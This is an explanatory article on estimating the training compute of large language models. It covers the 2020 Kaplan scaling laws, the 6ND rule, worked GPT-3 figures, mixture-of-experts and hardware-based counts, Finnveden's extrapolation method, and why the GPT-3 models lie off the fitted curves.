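# Projecting the training compute of large language models from scaling laws and the GPT-3 models

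## What a compute projection starts from: parameters, tokens, loss and FLOP

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, or computation, and researchers have found that its predictions improve with more computation in a surprisingly regular way. A scaling law is a formula that describes this improvement. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to estimate how well a larger run would do. They can also use it to estimate how much computation a model would need to achieve a level of performance that no model has reached yet. This estimate is called a compute projection.

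GPT-3 is a good starting point for a compute projection. It is a family of eight OpenAI models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists the size and training compute of each model.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. On average, it covers about three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, contains 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. The paper's models used a vocabulary of 50,257 different tokens.

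Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A lower loss means better predictions. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats. A probability of one in ten gives 2.30 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.61. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

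The loss cannot reach zero. The words "She was born in" have dozens of reasonable continuations, and no amount of training will enable a model to predict for certain which one the writer had in mind. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss.

Two losses are comparable only if both models were tested on the same text, tokenized in the same way. A projection that takes its curve from one laboratory and its target loss from another can therefore go wrong before any extrapolation.

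A model's parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and their count, N, is the model's size. The model trains on D tokens. The number of tokens per parameter, D/N, measures how long a model trained for its size, and it is 1.7 for the largest GPT-3 model. Researchers call a split between parameters and tokens compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

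An epoch is one pass through a dataset. GPT-3's training data combined five datasets, and OpenAI sampled the text it considered better more heavily relative to its size. The models trained on Wikipedia for 3.4 epochs but saw less than half of Common Crawl, a web scrape that came to 410 billion tokens after filtering. GPT-3's "300 billion tokens" is therefore the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Repeats don't change the compute estimate, since processing a sentence takes the same amount of arithmetic each time, but they can matter a lot for predicting the loss, because the model learns less from a second reading than from new text.

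### Power laws

The curves that relate loss to scale are mostly power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as N to the power −0.076, where N is the number of parameters, if the model has plenty of data and trains for long enough. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 nats. Under this law, a model ten times larger would have a loss of 2.52, one a hundred times larger 2.11, and one a thousand times larger 1.77. The improvements shrink (0.48, then 0.41, then 0.34), but the ratio between neighbouring values stays at 0.84. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the points form a straight line with a slope of −0.076. This appeals to forecasters because they can fit a line to the training runs they can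 afford and extend it to larger models.

Because the line is so shallow, estimating a model's size from a target loss is more sensitive to error than predicting loss from size. Cutting the loss by 5 per cent takes a model twice the size, and halving it takes one about 9,000 times the size. An error of just 1 per cent in the target loss shifts the required number of parameters by 14 per cent. The line also can't stay straight forever, since it would eventually pass below the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, but they acknowledged that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

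### Two questions that look alike

A scaling law can estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, though the estimate may be wrong. How much compute developers will buy is a separate question that depends on chip prices, electricity, investors and what customers will pay for. People often confuse the two, and treat a claim that some level of performance needs 10^26 FLOP as a forecast that somebody will use 10^26 FLOP by a certain year. The claim about performance can be true even if nobody ever pays for the run.

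Budgets limit training compute, but scaling laws don't account for them. OpenAI tried to remove from GPT-3's training data any text that overlapped with the tests it would later use, but a bug left some of the overlaps in. Brown and colleagues reported that retraining the model was too expensive.

Large developers use scaling laws when they plan compute purchases. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model of that name, describes how the company derived the compute it needed from scaling-law estimates, its data quality targets, the number of tokens and the efficiency it had observed in training. The company chose a relatively small model and trained it for much longer than would give the lowest loss per FLOP, because a small model is cheaper to run once people start using it. Even a correct estimate of the compute-optimal split would therefore not have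 predicted what the company bought.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run can be calculated from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with almost no other information.

Most parameters of a transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, are entries in large matrices. When a token passes through the network, each entry is used in one multiplication and one addition. For a model with N parameters, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

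The backward pass then computes how each parameter should change to reduce the loss, working through the layers from last to first. For each layer, it computes how the loss depends on that layer's parameters. It also computes how the loss depends on the numbers the layer received from the one before, because the earlier layer's calculation needs that result. Across all layers, each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass comes to 4N. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives the same two-to-one ratio, except for the first layer, which has nothing before it. Updating the parameters adds little compute because it happens only once per batch of text. The largest GPT-3 model used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, so it updated its parameters only about 100,000 times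 during training.

Two operations forwards and four backwards make six:

C = 6ND

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers gives a training compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Papers from this period often give training compute in petaflop/s-days, or PF-days. One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a full day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so GPT-3 took 3,640 PF-days to train.

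"FLOPS" or "FLOP/s" usually means operations per second, while the FLOP in a training run are the total number of operations. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves every figure. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers do when they advertise peak speeds.

An appendix to the GPT-3 paper applies the rule to all eight models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The last column here is calculated by division.

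| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training FLOP | PF-days | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 | 2.25 × 10^20 | 2.60 | 2,400 |
| GPT-3 Medium | 356 | 6.41 × 10^20 | 7.42 | 843 |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 | 1.37 × 10^21 | 15.8 | 395 |
| GPT-3 XL | 1,320 | 2.38 × 10^21 | 27.5 | 227 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2,650 | 4.77 × 10^21 | 55.2 | 113 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6,660 | 1.20 × 10^22 | 139 | 45 |
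| GPT-3 13B | 12,850 | 2.31 × 10^22 | 268 | 23 |
| GPT-3 175B | 174,600 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 1.7 |

The seven smaller models together used about a seventh of the compute of the largest one, which is why a laboratory can train a whole series to fit a curve. But the models are unevenly spaced. Compute grows by at most a factor of three at each step among the first seven, then by a factor of almost fourteen between the seventh and the largest. Any line fitted to these points therefore depends heavily on the largest run.

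### What the count leaves out

The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Comparing tokens takes operations that involve no parameters, and the number of these operations grows with the length of the context, the text the model considers at once. Brown and colleagues omitted them because they typically make up less than 10 per cent of the total compute.

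According to the formulas in Kaplan and colleagues, the extra work of comparing tokens, as a share of the parameter work, is the context length divided by twelve times the network's width. The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. The largest GPT-3 model has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so the share is 1.4 per cent. For GPT-3 Small, with a width of 768, it would be 22 per cent if every layer compared every token with all earlier ones. OpenAI reduced this work by limiting every second layer to comparisons within part of the context.

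Leaving out the compute used to compare tokens matters when contexts are long. A network as wide as GPT-3 would use as much compute on comparing tokens as on everything else once its context reached about 147,000 tokens, and MAI-Thinking-1 handles 256,000. Its designers limited this compute by restricting five out of every six attention layers to a window of 512 tokens.

The parameter count also depends on whether it includes embeddings, the parameters that turn each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers when it enters the network. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them from N because this gave cleaner curves, but the table above includes them. The difference hardly matters for the largest model, where embeddings are 0.4 per cent of the parameters. In GPT-3 Small they are about a third, and excluding them lowers the training compute figure from 2.25 × 10^20 to 1.53 × 10^20 FLOP.

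The parameter count that includes embeddings probably better reflects the arithmetic the chips did. Looking up an embedding takes no arithmetic, but turning the model's final numbers into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens takes about as much as if the embeddings had been ordinary parameters. Comparisons of the small GPT-3 models with the 2020 curves should still use the count without embeddings, because the curves do.

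Developers train many versions of a model before the final one, and some runs fail. Epoch AI recommends leaving these trial runs out of compute estimates, partly because developers seldom publish the figures. This is sensible for comparing finished models, but less so for estimating all the compute a developer used to produce one. Before MAI-Base-1, the model from which MAI-Thinking-1 was developed, Microsoft AI trained a predecessor with 23 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens, 30 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the earlier run used two thirds as much compute as the final run. The company also trained a series of smaller test models of different sizes.

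Later stages of training are also missing. MAI-Base-1 was trained on another 3.55 trillion tokens after its main run, which adds about 12 per cent. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The scaling laws for loss do not cover that stage.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

GPT-3 uses every parameter for every token, but many newer models use only some of theirs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In MAI-Base-1, each token passes through 8 of the 512 experts in an expert layer. The model has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for any one token.

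Only the active parameters are used to process each token, so only they belong in the formula. Six times 34.7 billion active parameters times 30 trillion tokens gives 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twenty times GPT-3's compute. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, 28 times too much. The same mistake would be slightly larger for the open model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The correct count for that model is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is only about four times GPT-3's compute, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters and was trained on nearly sixty times as much text.

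Predicting loss from compute is harder for mixture-of-experts models, because the parameters a token doesn't use still help lower the loss. Microsoft AI kept the number of experts per token at 8 and raised the number available from 256 to 1,024. The models with more experts reached the same loss on the company's own tests with less compute. Since the loss depends on more than the active parameter count, a law fitted to models like GPT-3 can't be applied just by setting N to that count.

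### Counting from the hardware

Sometimes a developer publishes neither N nor D, but does reveal which chips it used and for how long. That allows a second estimate:

FLOP = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' advertised peak speed that they deliver on useful work. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI cites a figure of about 25 per cent for GPT-3, and the guide suggests assuming 30 per cent for a language model when no better estimate is available.

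Microsoft AI published enough about MAI-Base-1 to try both methods on one model. The company used 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, at a utilisation of about 20 per cent. The run lost 51 hours to interruptions and slowdowns and achieved 90 per cent of its ideal pace, so it must have lasted around 510 hours, of which 459 were productive. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and productive time gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 8 per cent above the 6.2 × 10^24 calculated from the parameter count.

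This close agreement is not much of a test, because the hardware estimate already depends on an operation count. Microsoft AI calculates utilisation by counting the operations in each training step and comparing them with the peak. The agreement does show that the published figures are consistent with each other. The small excess is in the expected direction, since the company's count includes attention. The figure of "about 20 per cent" is also rounded, and a true value of 18.5 per cent would be enough to close the gap.

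An outsider who has to guess the utilisation will make a less accurate estimate. When Epoch AI estimated compute for several models both by counting operations and from hardware use, the results differed by up to a factor of 1.7, and it advises counting operations whenever the information exists. Using the wrong peak speed also causes errors, because a chip has a different peak for each number format, and the less precise formats are faster. Microsoft AI did part of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format but measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so a calculation that uses its 20 per cent figure must also use the 16-bit peak.

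### From target to cost

A projection puts these pieces in order:

target → loss → parameters and tokens → FLOP → cost

A compute projection starts with a capability of interest, such as passing a certain exam, and estimates the loss at which a model would have it. This is the least reliable step, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, while the exam covers a narrower range. A scaling law then gives the parameters and tokens that should reach that loss, provided the fitted curve still holds far beyond the runs used to fit it. The multiplication above converts these to FLOP.

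To estimate the cost, you divide the training FLOP by the speed the chips actually achieve, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price of a chip. At the speed of the MAI-Base-1 run, Microsoft's cluster would complete GPT-3's training compute in about 21 hours. The MAI-Base-1 run used about 4.2 million chip-hours, so each dollar in the hourly price adds about $4.2 million to its cost.

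## Turning a target loss into a FLOP budget with the 2020 laws

The formulas used to project from GPT-3 come from experiments that OpenAI published in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2. The largest GPT-3 model has more than a hundred times as many parameters as their largest, so applying their formulas to GPT-3 is already an extrapolation.

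Most runs lasted 250,000 updates with batches of 524,288 tokens, which comes to 131 billion tokens per run, or about six passes through the full dataset. The team also varied the network's shape while holding its size fixed, and found that shape had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. This is why the formulas include the number of parameters but not the network's depth or width.

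### Four formulas

To isolate the effect of size, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the whole dataset until the loss had almost stopped improving. To isolate the effect of data, they trained a model with about 700 million parameters on subsets of the dataset and stopped each run once the test loss no longer fell. For compute, they compared the training curves of all their models and noted the lowest loss any model reached with a given amount of compute. A fourth formula covers size and data together.

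| Law | Formula | What it assumes about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Size law | L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Ample data, and training until the loss stops improving |
| Data law | L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | A model big enough not to be the bottleneck, and training that stops when the test loss stops falling |
| Compute law | L(C_min) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050, with C_min in PF-days | The best model size for the budget, ample data and small batches |
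| Joint law | L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103 | Training that stops when the test loss stops falling |

The large constants have no deep meaning. In the size law, 8.8 × 10^13 is the number of parameters at which the formula would give a loss of 1 nat, and this constant would change with a different vocabulary. None of the four formulas includes an irreducible loss.

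C_min has a subscript because the compute needed to reach a given loss depends on batch size. Doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of updates a model needs, up to what researchers call the critical batch size. Beyond that, most of the extra text in each batch is wasted. C_min is the compute a run would need with batches far below the critical size, where little is wasted but training takes very many updates. A run at the critical batch size uses twice C_min. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same batch size for nearly every run, so they converted their measurements to C_min before fitting the curve, and they recommended the converted version for predictions.

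The joint law has one term for the shortage of parameters and one for the shortage of data. It predicts a loss of 2.42 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. Doubling the text lowers the loss to 2.37, but no amount of text would bring it below 2.32, because the parameter term doesn't change. Kaplan and colleagues chose the formula partly because it reduces to the size law when data is unlimited and to the data law when model size is unlimited. They also wanted the harm from overfitting to shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is large. Overfitting means learning quirks of the training text that don't carry over to new text. They admitted that the theoretical case for this requirement was weak, and relied mainly on the formula's fit to their data. The fit was good except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates.

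Later work partly supports the joint law. Its outer exponent makes size and data interact, so that extra parameters help more when there is more training text. The law that largely replaced it, from the 2022 Chinchilla study, adds a size term to a data term, with no interaction. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, looked for the interaction in a grid of 404 training runs and found it throughout. But when they fitted a law with a free outer exponent to that grid and to one of their own, the exponent came out between 0.31 and 0.45, well above the 2020 value of 0.103. This suggests that the 2020 law is right to include an interaction but makes it too strong. The exponents aren't directly comparable, though, because the newer law includes an irreducible loss that the 2020 law lacks, and a change in that loss can partly offset a change in the exponent when the law is fitted.

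*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It fits the joint law to runs that all had the same number of tokens per parameter, then predicts the loss of runs with other ratios. The joint law explained about half of the variation in loss among those other runs, compared with 78 per cent for the Chinchilla law. Part of the error arose because, in some fits, the fitting program left two of the constants at their starting values. Kaplan and colleagues varied model size and data separately, so their own fit should be less affected.

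### Why the extra compute should go into size

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger model. In their measurements, the best model size grew as C_min^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C_min^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times as large and trains on 1.9 times as many tokens.

The reason lies in the shape of the training curves. After an initial phase, the loss of a model with N parameters after S updates followed

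L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S counts the updates the run would have needed with very large batches. Doubling the number of updates cuts the second term by 41 per cent, while doubling the size cuts the first by only 5 per cent. At the best split of a fixed budget, the second term works out at about a tenth of the first. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches that point after roughly 14,000 updates. A model a thousand times larger gets there after 28,000. Since the number of updates hardly needs to grow, almost all the additional text goes into larger batches, and most of the additional compute goes into parameters.

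A developer who follows this advice stops training while the loss is still about 10 per cent above the value it would eventually reach with more training. Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss was much closer to that value. By the paper's formulas, a model that stops at 10 per cent needs 65 per cent less compute than one that stops at 2 per cent to reach the same loss, because it has 2.7 times as many parameters but needs 7.7 times fewer updates. The model need not be exactly the best size, since any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

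Later work has not supported the exponent of 0.73. The Chinchilla study put it at 0.50, which means that model size and data should grow at the same rate. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the difference to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, so the count without them rises faster than the total. To test this explanation, Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla law was correct, simulated training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, and measured the exponent without embeddings. They got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five very small models and measured an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

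If they are right, 0.73 describes small models and should not be extended to large ones, as developers did for about two years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that training with the 2020 split took 1.75 times the compute needed with the Chinchilla split at the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022.

### From a target loss to FLOP

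To turn a target loss into a budget with these formulas, you can either solve the compute law for C_min or search the joint law for the combination of parameters and tokens that reaches the target with the least compute.

Solving the compute law takes one line:

C_min = 3.1 × 10^8 × L^(−20) PF-days

For a target of 1.80 nats, this gives 2,430 PF-days, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training at the critical batch size would double this budget. The budget is very sensitive to the target because the exponent is 1/0.050, or 20. Lowering the target by 1 per cent raises the budget by 22 per cent.

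Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the joint law instead. He wanted to know how much compute a successor to GPT-3 would need to do well on benchmarks. He had fitted benchmark scores to the models' losses, so he needed a formula to convert loss to FLOP. The compute law already assumes the best use of a budget, but he rejected it because, for large enough budgets, it conflicts with the scaling-law paper's other formulas about data.

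The joint law leaves a choice to make, because many combinations of N and D give the same loss. These three all give 1.80 nats:

| Parameters | Tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| 59 billion | 141 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 |
| 175 billion | 81 billion | 8.5 × 10^22 |

A model with 30 billion parameters is only just big enough to reach the target loss, because one with fewer than 28 billion would miss it however much text it was trained on. A model with 175 billion parameters needs less text but more compute per token. The combination of model size and text that takes the least compute lies between these two, and a short derivation gives it.

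### Minimising 6ND

Write the joint law with symbols for its constants:

L = [(N_c/N)^s + D_c/D]^α_D, where s = α_N/α_D

Raising both sides to the power 1/α_D removes the outer exponent. Call the result K:

K = L^(1/α_D) = (N_c/N)^s + D_c/D

Once you have chosen a target loss, K is a fixed number. Now call the parameter term x and the data term y, so that x + y = K. Larger models have a smaller x, and more text gives a smaller y. Solving each term for the quantity inside it gives

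N = N_c / x^(1/s) and D = D_c / y

Training compute is 6ND, and its only variable part is x^(1/s) × y, which is in the denominator. Compute is therefore lowest when x^(1/s) × y is largest, subject to x + y = K.

Suppose you move a tiny amount e from y to x. The factor x^(1/s) grows by a fraction e/(sx), and the factor y shrinks by a fraction e/y. As long as the gain is bigger than the loss, the move is worth making. At the best point the two are equal, so sx = y. Putting the original expressions back gives

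D = (D_c/s) × (N/N_c)^s

This equation says how much text belongs with each model size. Since x + y = K and y = sx, it also follows that x = K/(1 + s), which gives both quantities directly from the target:

N = N_c × ((1 + s)/K)^(1/s)

D = D_c × (1 + s)/(sK)

Finnveden used α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13 from the joint fit. These values give s = 0.738, so a model ten times larger should be trained on 5.5 times as much text.

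For a target of 1.80 nats, K is 1.80 to the power 1/0.103, or 301. Dividing by 1.738 gives 173 for the parameter term and leaves 128 for the data term. The number of parameters is then 6.4 × 10^13 divided by 173^1.355, which is 5.9 × 10^10. The number of tokens is 1.8 × 10^13 divided by 128, or 1.4 × 10^11. Six times their product is 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP, or 580 PF-days. The same steps for two neighbouring targets show how fast the budget climbs:

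| Target loss | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 15 billion | 51 billion | 4.5 × 10^21 |
| 1.80 | 59 billion | 141 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 |
| 1.60 | 279 billion | 442 billion | 7.4 × 10^23 |

The first step down of 0.2 nats multiplies the compute by 11, and the next by 15.

At a loss of 1.80 nats, the compute law gives a FLOP budget four times as large as this method does. Most of that gap probably comes from the number of passes through the data. The joint law gives the loss of a model trained until it stops improving, and the models it was fitted to made several passes through their data, but 6ND counts the compute for only one. 6ND is therefore a lower limit on the training compute, as Finnveden says, and he calculated that GPT-3 had used about six times the minimum for its loss.

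He expected the limit to become a fair estimate for bigger models because they learn more from each token and so need fewer passes before they stop improving. He assumed that one pass would be enough above roughly 10^12 parameters. No one had trained a dense language model of that size when he wrote, and he acknowledged that it might take longer than expected to get down to a single pass. He thought the true compute was unlikely to exceed his figure by more than GPT-3's factor of six.

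Finnveden also applies constants from WebText2 to losses that OpenAI measured for the GPT-3 models on GPT-3's own validation data. One of these datasets may be harder to predict than the other, and the budget is sensitive to the difference because the FLOP vary as the loss to the power −22.9. A 1 per cent mismatch in loss changes the budget by about a quarter, and a 5 per cent mismatch changes it by a factor of three.

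### A run with 100 times GPT-3's compute

Both methods can also start from a budget. Suppose a developer has 100 times the compute of GPT-3, or 3.14 × 10^25 FLOP. With the compute law's split, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73, which is a 29-fold increase. With the method that minimises 6ND, it grows as C^(1/(1 + s)), or C^0.575, which is a 14-fold increase. In each case, the number of tokens grows by the remaining factor.

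| | Split that goes with the compute law | Minimum 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in parameters | 29-fold | 14-fold |
| Growth in tokens | 3.5-fold | 7-fold |
| Parameters, starting from GPT-3's 175 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Tokens, starting from GPT-3's 300 billion | 1.0 trillion | 2.1 trillion |

The developer would thus build a model twice as large with one method as with the other, and train it on half as much text. The larger model would take about twice as much compute per token to run, but a developer training the smaller one would run out of text sooner.

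These sizes assume that GPT-3 itself had the right split to begin with. By the minimum-6ND method it very nearly did. For GPT-3's compute, the formulas give 170 billion parameters and 307 billion tokens. The 2020 split would have made GPT-3 a good deal larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts that split from PF-days into FLOP:

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

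The 2020 fit of optimal model size to compute gives about 510 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute. For 100 times as much compute, it gives 15 trillion parameters and 350 billion tokens. Minimising 6ND instead gives 2.4 trillion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens. The fit's figures treat all the compute as C_min. In a run at the critical batch size, only half the compute would count as C_min, and the fit would give about 9 trillion parameters. Even then, the paper's two methods differ almost fourfold on model size.

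### The other set of constants

Kaplan and colleagues published two sets of constants for size and data. Finnveden used the set they obtained by fitting size and data together. The separate laws for size and data have an α_D of 0.095 instead of 0.103, a D_c of 5.4 × 10^13 instead of 1.8 × 10^13, and an N_c of 8.8 × 10^13 instead of 6.4 × 10^13. Kaplan and colleagues described the difference as very slight.

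Using the separate constants has a fairly small effect on a predicted loss but a much larger one on a FLOP budget. When Finnveden repeated his calculation with them, his final FLOP estimates rose by a factor of 2 to 5. For a target of 1.80 nats, the derivation above gives 80 billion parameters, 250 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP with these constants, which is 2.4 times the earlier FLOP figure. The ratio grows as the target loss falls, reaching 3.3 at 1.20 nats.

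Outsiders cannot easily tell which set is better. Su, Tian and colleagues (2024) say in *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* that the 2020 paper omits details needed to derive its formulas exactly. The joint fit is the more natural choice for a method that trades model size against data, because it uses runs in which both varied. Finnveden treated the factor of 2 to 5 as a lower bound on the uncertainty of his projection. Both sets come from the same laboratory, the same text and largely the same training runs, so comparing them cannot reveal errors they share.

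## Why GPT-3 and its smaller siblings lie off the fitted curve

The eight GPT-3 models don't fall where the 2020 formulas would place compute-optimal runs. By the joint law, the smaller ones should have a lower loss than compute-optimal models of the same size. The largest used about six times the compute that Finnveden calculates from its loss. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas also fitted some of their own runs badly. These deviations have different causes, and a forecaster should treat them differently, although each appears on a graph as a point off the line.

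### Eight sizes, one amount of text

Brown and colleagues trained models of many sizes to test whether loss falls as a power law of size. They gave every model 300 billion tokens, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of size. As a result, GPT-3 Small had 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest model had 1.7, and no rule for allocating compute efficiently would produce both ratios.

GPT-3 Small's 2,400 training tokens per parameter was not extreme at the time. RoBERTa-Base, an earlier language model that also had 125 million parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 16,000 per parameter.

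According to the blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a model may eventually stop learning because it runs out of capacity, because it runs out of new data, or because its updates become so noisy that it forgets as fast as it learns. GPT-3 Small had probably run out of capacity, because by the joint law its loss after 300 billion tokens was within 0.1 per cent of what it could reach with unlimited text.

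The joint law also predicts how much the extra text lowered each model's loss. The table compares each model's predicted loss after 300 billion tokens with its predicted loss had it been trained on the amount of text that minimises 6ND. The parameter counts exclude embeddings, as the law requires.

| Model | Tokens that minimise 6ND | Predicted loss with those tokens | Predicted loss with 300 billion |
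|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 1.1 billion | 2.96 | 2.80 |
| GPT-3 XL | 8.0 billion | 2.42 | 2.29 |
| GPT-3 13B | 45 billion | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| GPT-3 175B | 312 billion | 1.66 | 1.66 |

GPT-3 Small was trained on about 270 times the recommended amount of text, which lowers its predicted loss by 5.5 per cent. Even unlimited text would not have lowered it much further. When compute is split optimally between model size and training text, the data term is always 0.738 times the parameter term, so a compute-optimal model of any size has a loss 5.9 per cent above what it would reach with unlimited text. The largest GPT-3 model was trained on almost exactly the recommended amount, so its predicted loss is not reduced in this way.

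### The same points mislead in opposite directions

If a forecaster plots these losses against model size and draws a straight line through them, the line will be too shallow, because the extra text has lowered its left end but not its right. Fitted to the predicted losses of all eight models, the line has an exponent of 0.069, while the compute-optimal models would give 0.076. With the lower exponent, halving the loss requires a model about 23,000 times larger, rather than about 9,000 times.

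Finnveden describes this error as a slope that is too low and an intercept that is too high, referring to benchmark accuracy, where higher is better. On a graph of loss, the line starts too low. In both cases, small models look too good, and the benefit of making a model larger looks too small.

Plotting the losses against compute reverses the error. All eight models trained on the same amount of text, so their compute is proportional to their size, and the predicted losses still fall with an exponent of 0.069. If each compute budget were split optimally between model size and training text, the exponent would be only 0.044. The small models lie above the compute-optimal curve because they used far more compute than their loss required, which makes the line through them too steep. The line implies that cutting the loss by 20 per cent takes 25 times the compute, whereas it takes about 160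 times with the best split.

According to the joint law, a model with 180 million parameters could reach the same loss as GPT-3 Small on 1.9 billion tokens, with about a seventieth of the compute. The true saving would be smaller, because a model this small would need to train on its text more than once.

Finnveden avoids the problem by fitting benchmark scores to loss, which already reflects both model size and training text. Brown and colleagues avoid it by plotting each model's loss throughout training, not just at the end, and comparing the results with a trend for compute-efficient runs. Their graph therefore includes the early part of a small model's run, before further training became an inefficient use of compute. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gives the exponent of the GPT-3 trend as 0.048, close to the 0.050 of the 2020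 compute law.

A loss read partway through a long training run is somewhat higher than the final loss of a shorter run planned to end at that point. This is because the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, falls during training, and Kaplan and colleagues found that letting it fall to zero tends to lower the loss further near the end.

### The sixfold gap

According to the joint law, the largest model had the right amount of text for its size, so training every model on the same number of tokens can't explain why it lies off the curve. Finnveden read the models' losses off a graph in the GPT-3 paper. His factor of six corresponds to a loss of about 1.80 nats. The minimum compute for that loss is 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP, and GPT-3 used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

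The discrepancy is much smaller in loss than in compute. A loss of 1.80 nats is only 8 per cent above the 1.66 that the joint law predicts for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. But the compute budget varies as the loss to the power −22.9, so an 8 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute.

Finnveden attributes the gap to the extra passes that a model of this size needs, which 6ND leaves out. A blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *the scaling inconsistency*, explains this by comparing a model to a machine that extracts ore from a quarry. Each piece of text has a limited amount to learn. A small model extracts a little of it on each pass, and a larger one extracts more. A sufficiently large model would extract nearly everything on the first pass, after which only more text would help.

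GPT-3 didn't make several passes. The epoch counts that OpenAI published for its five datasets imply that the 300 billion tokens included about 238 billion distinct ones, so the model saw its text 1.26 times on average. If Finnveden is right, GPT-3 therefore stopped before it had finished learning, and further passes over the same text would have brought its loss down from 1.80 towards 1.66. (Counting only the distinct tokens, the joint law gives 1.68.)

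### Did GPT-3 stop too early?

The training-curve formula and the compute law allow a check, because unlike the joint law they don't assume that training has finished. The training-curve formula counts updates as if the batches were very large, so GPT-3's must first be converted. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the critical batch size as

B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens

At a loss of 1.77, the estimated critical batch size is about 13 million tokens, four times GPT-3's batch of 3.2 million. GPT-3's 94,000 updates are therefore equivalent to about 18,000 large-batch updates. The training-curve formula predicts a loss of 1.77 nats, of which 1.58 comes from the limited number of parameters and 0.19 from the limited number of updates.

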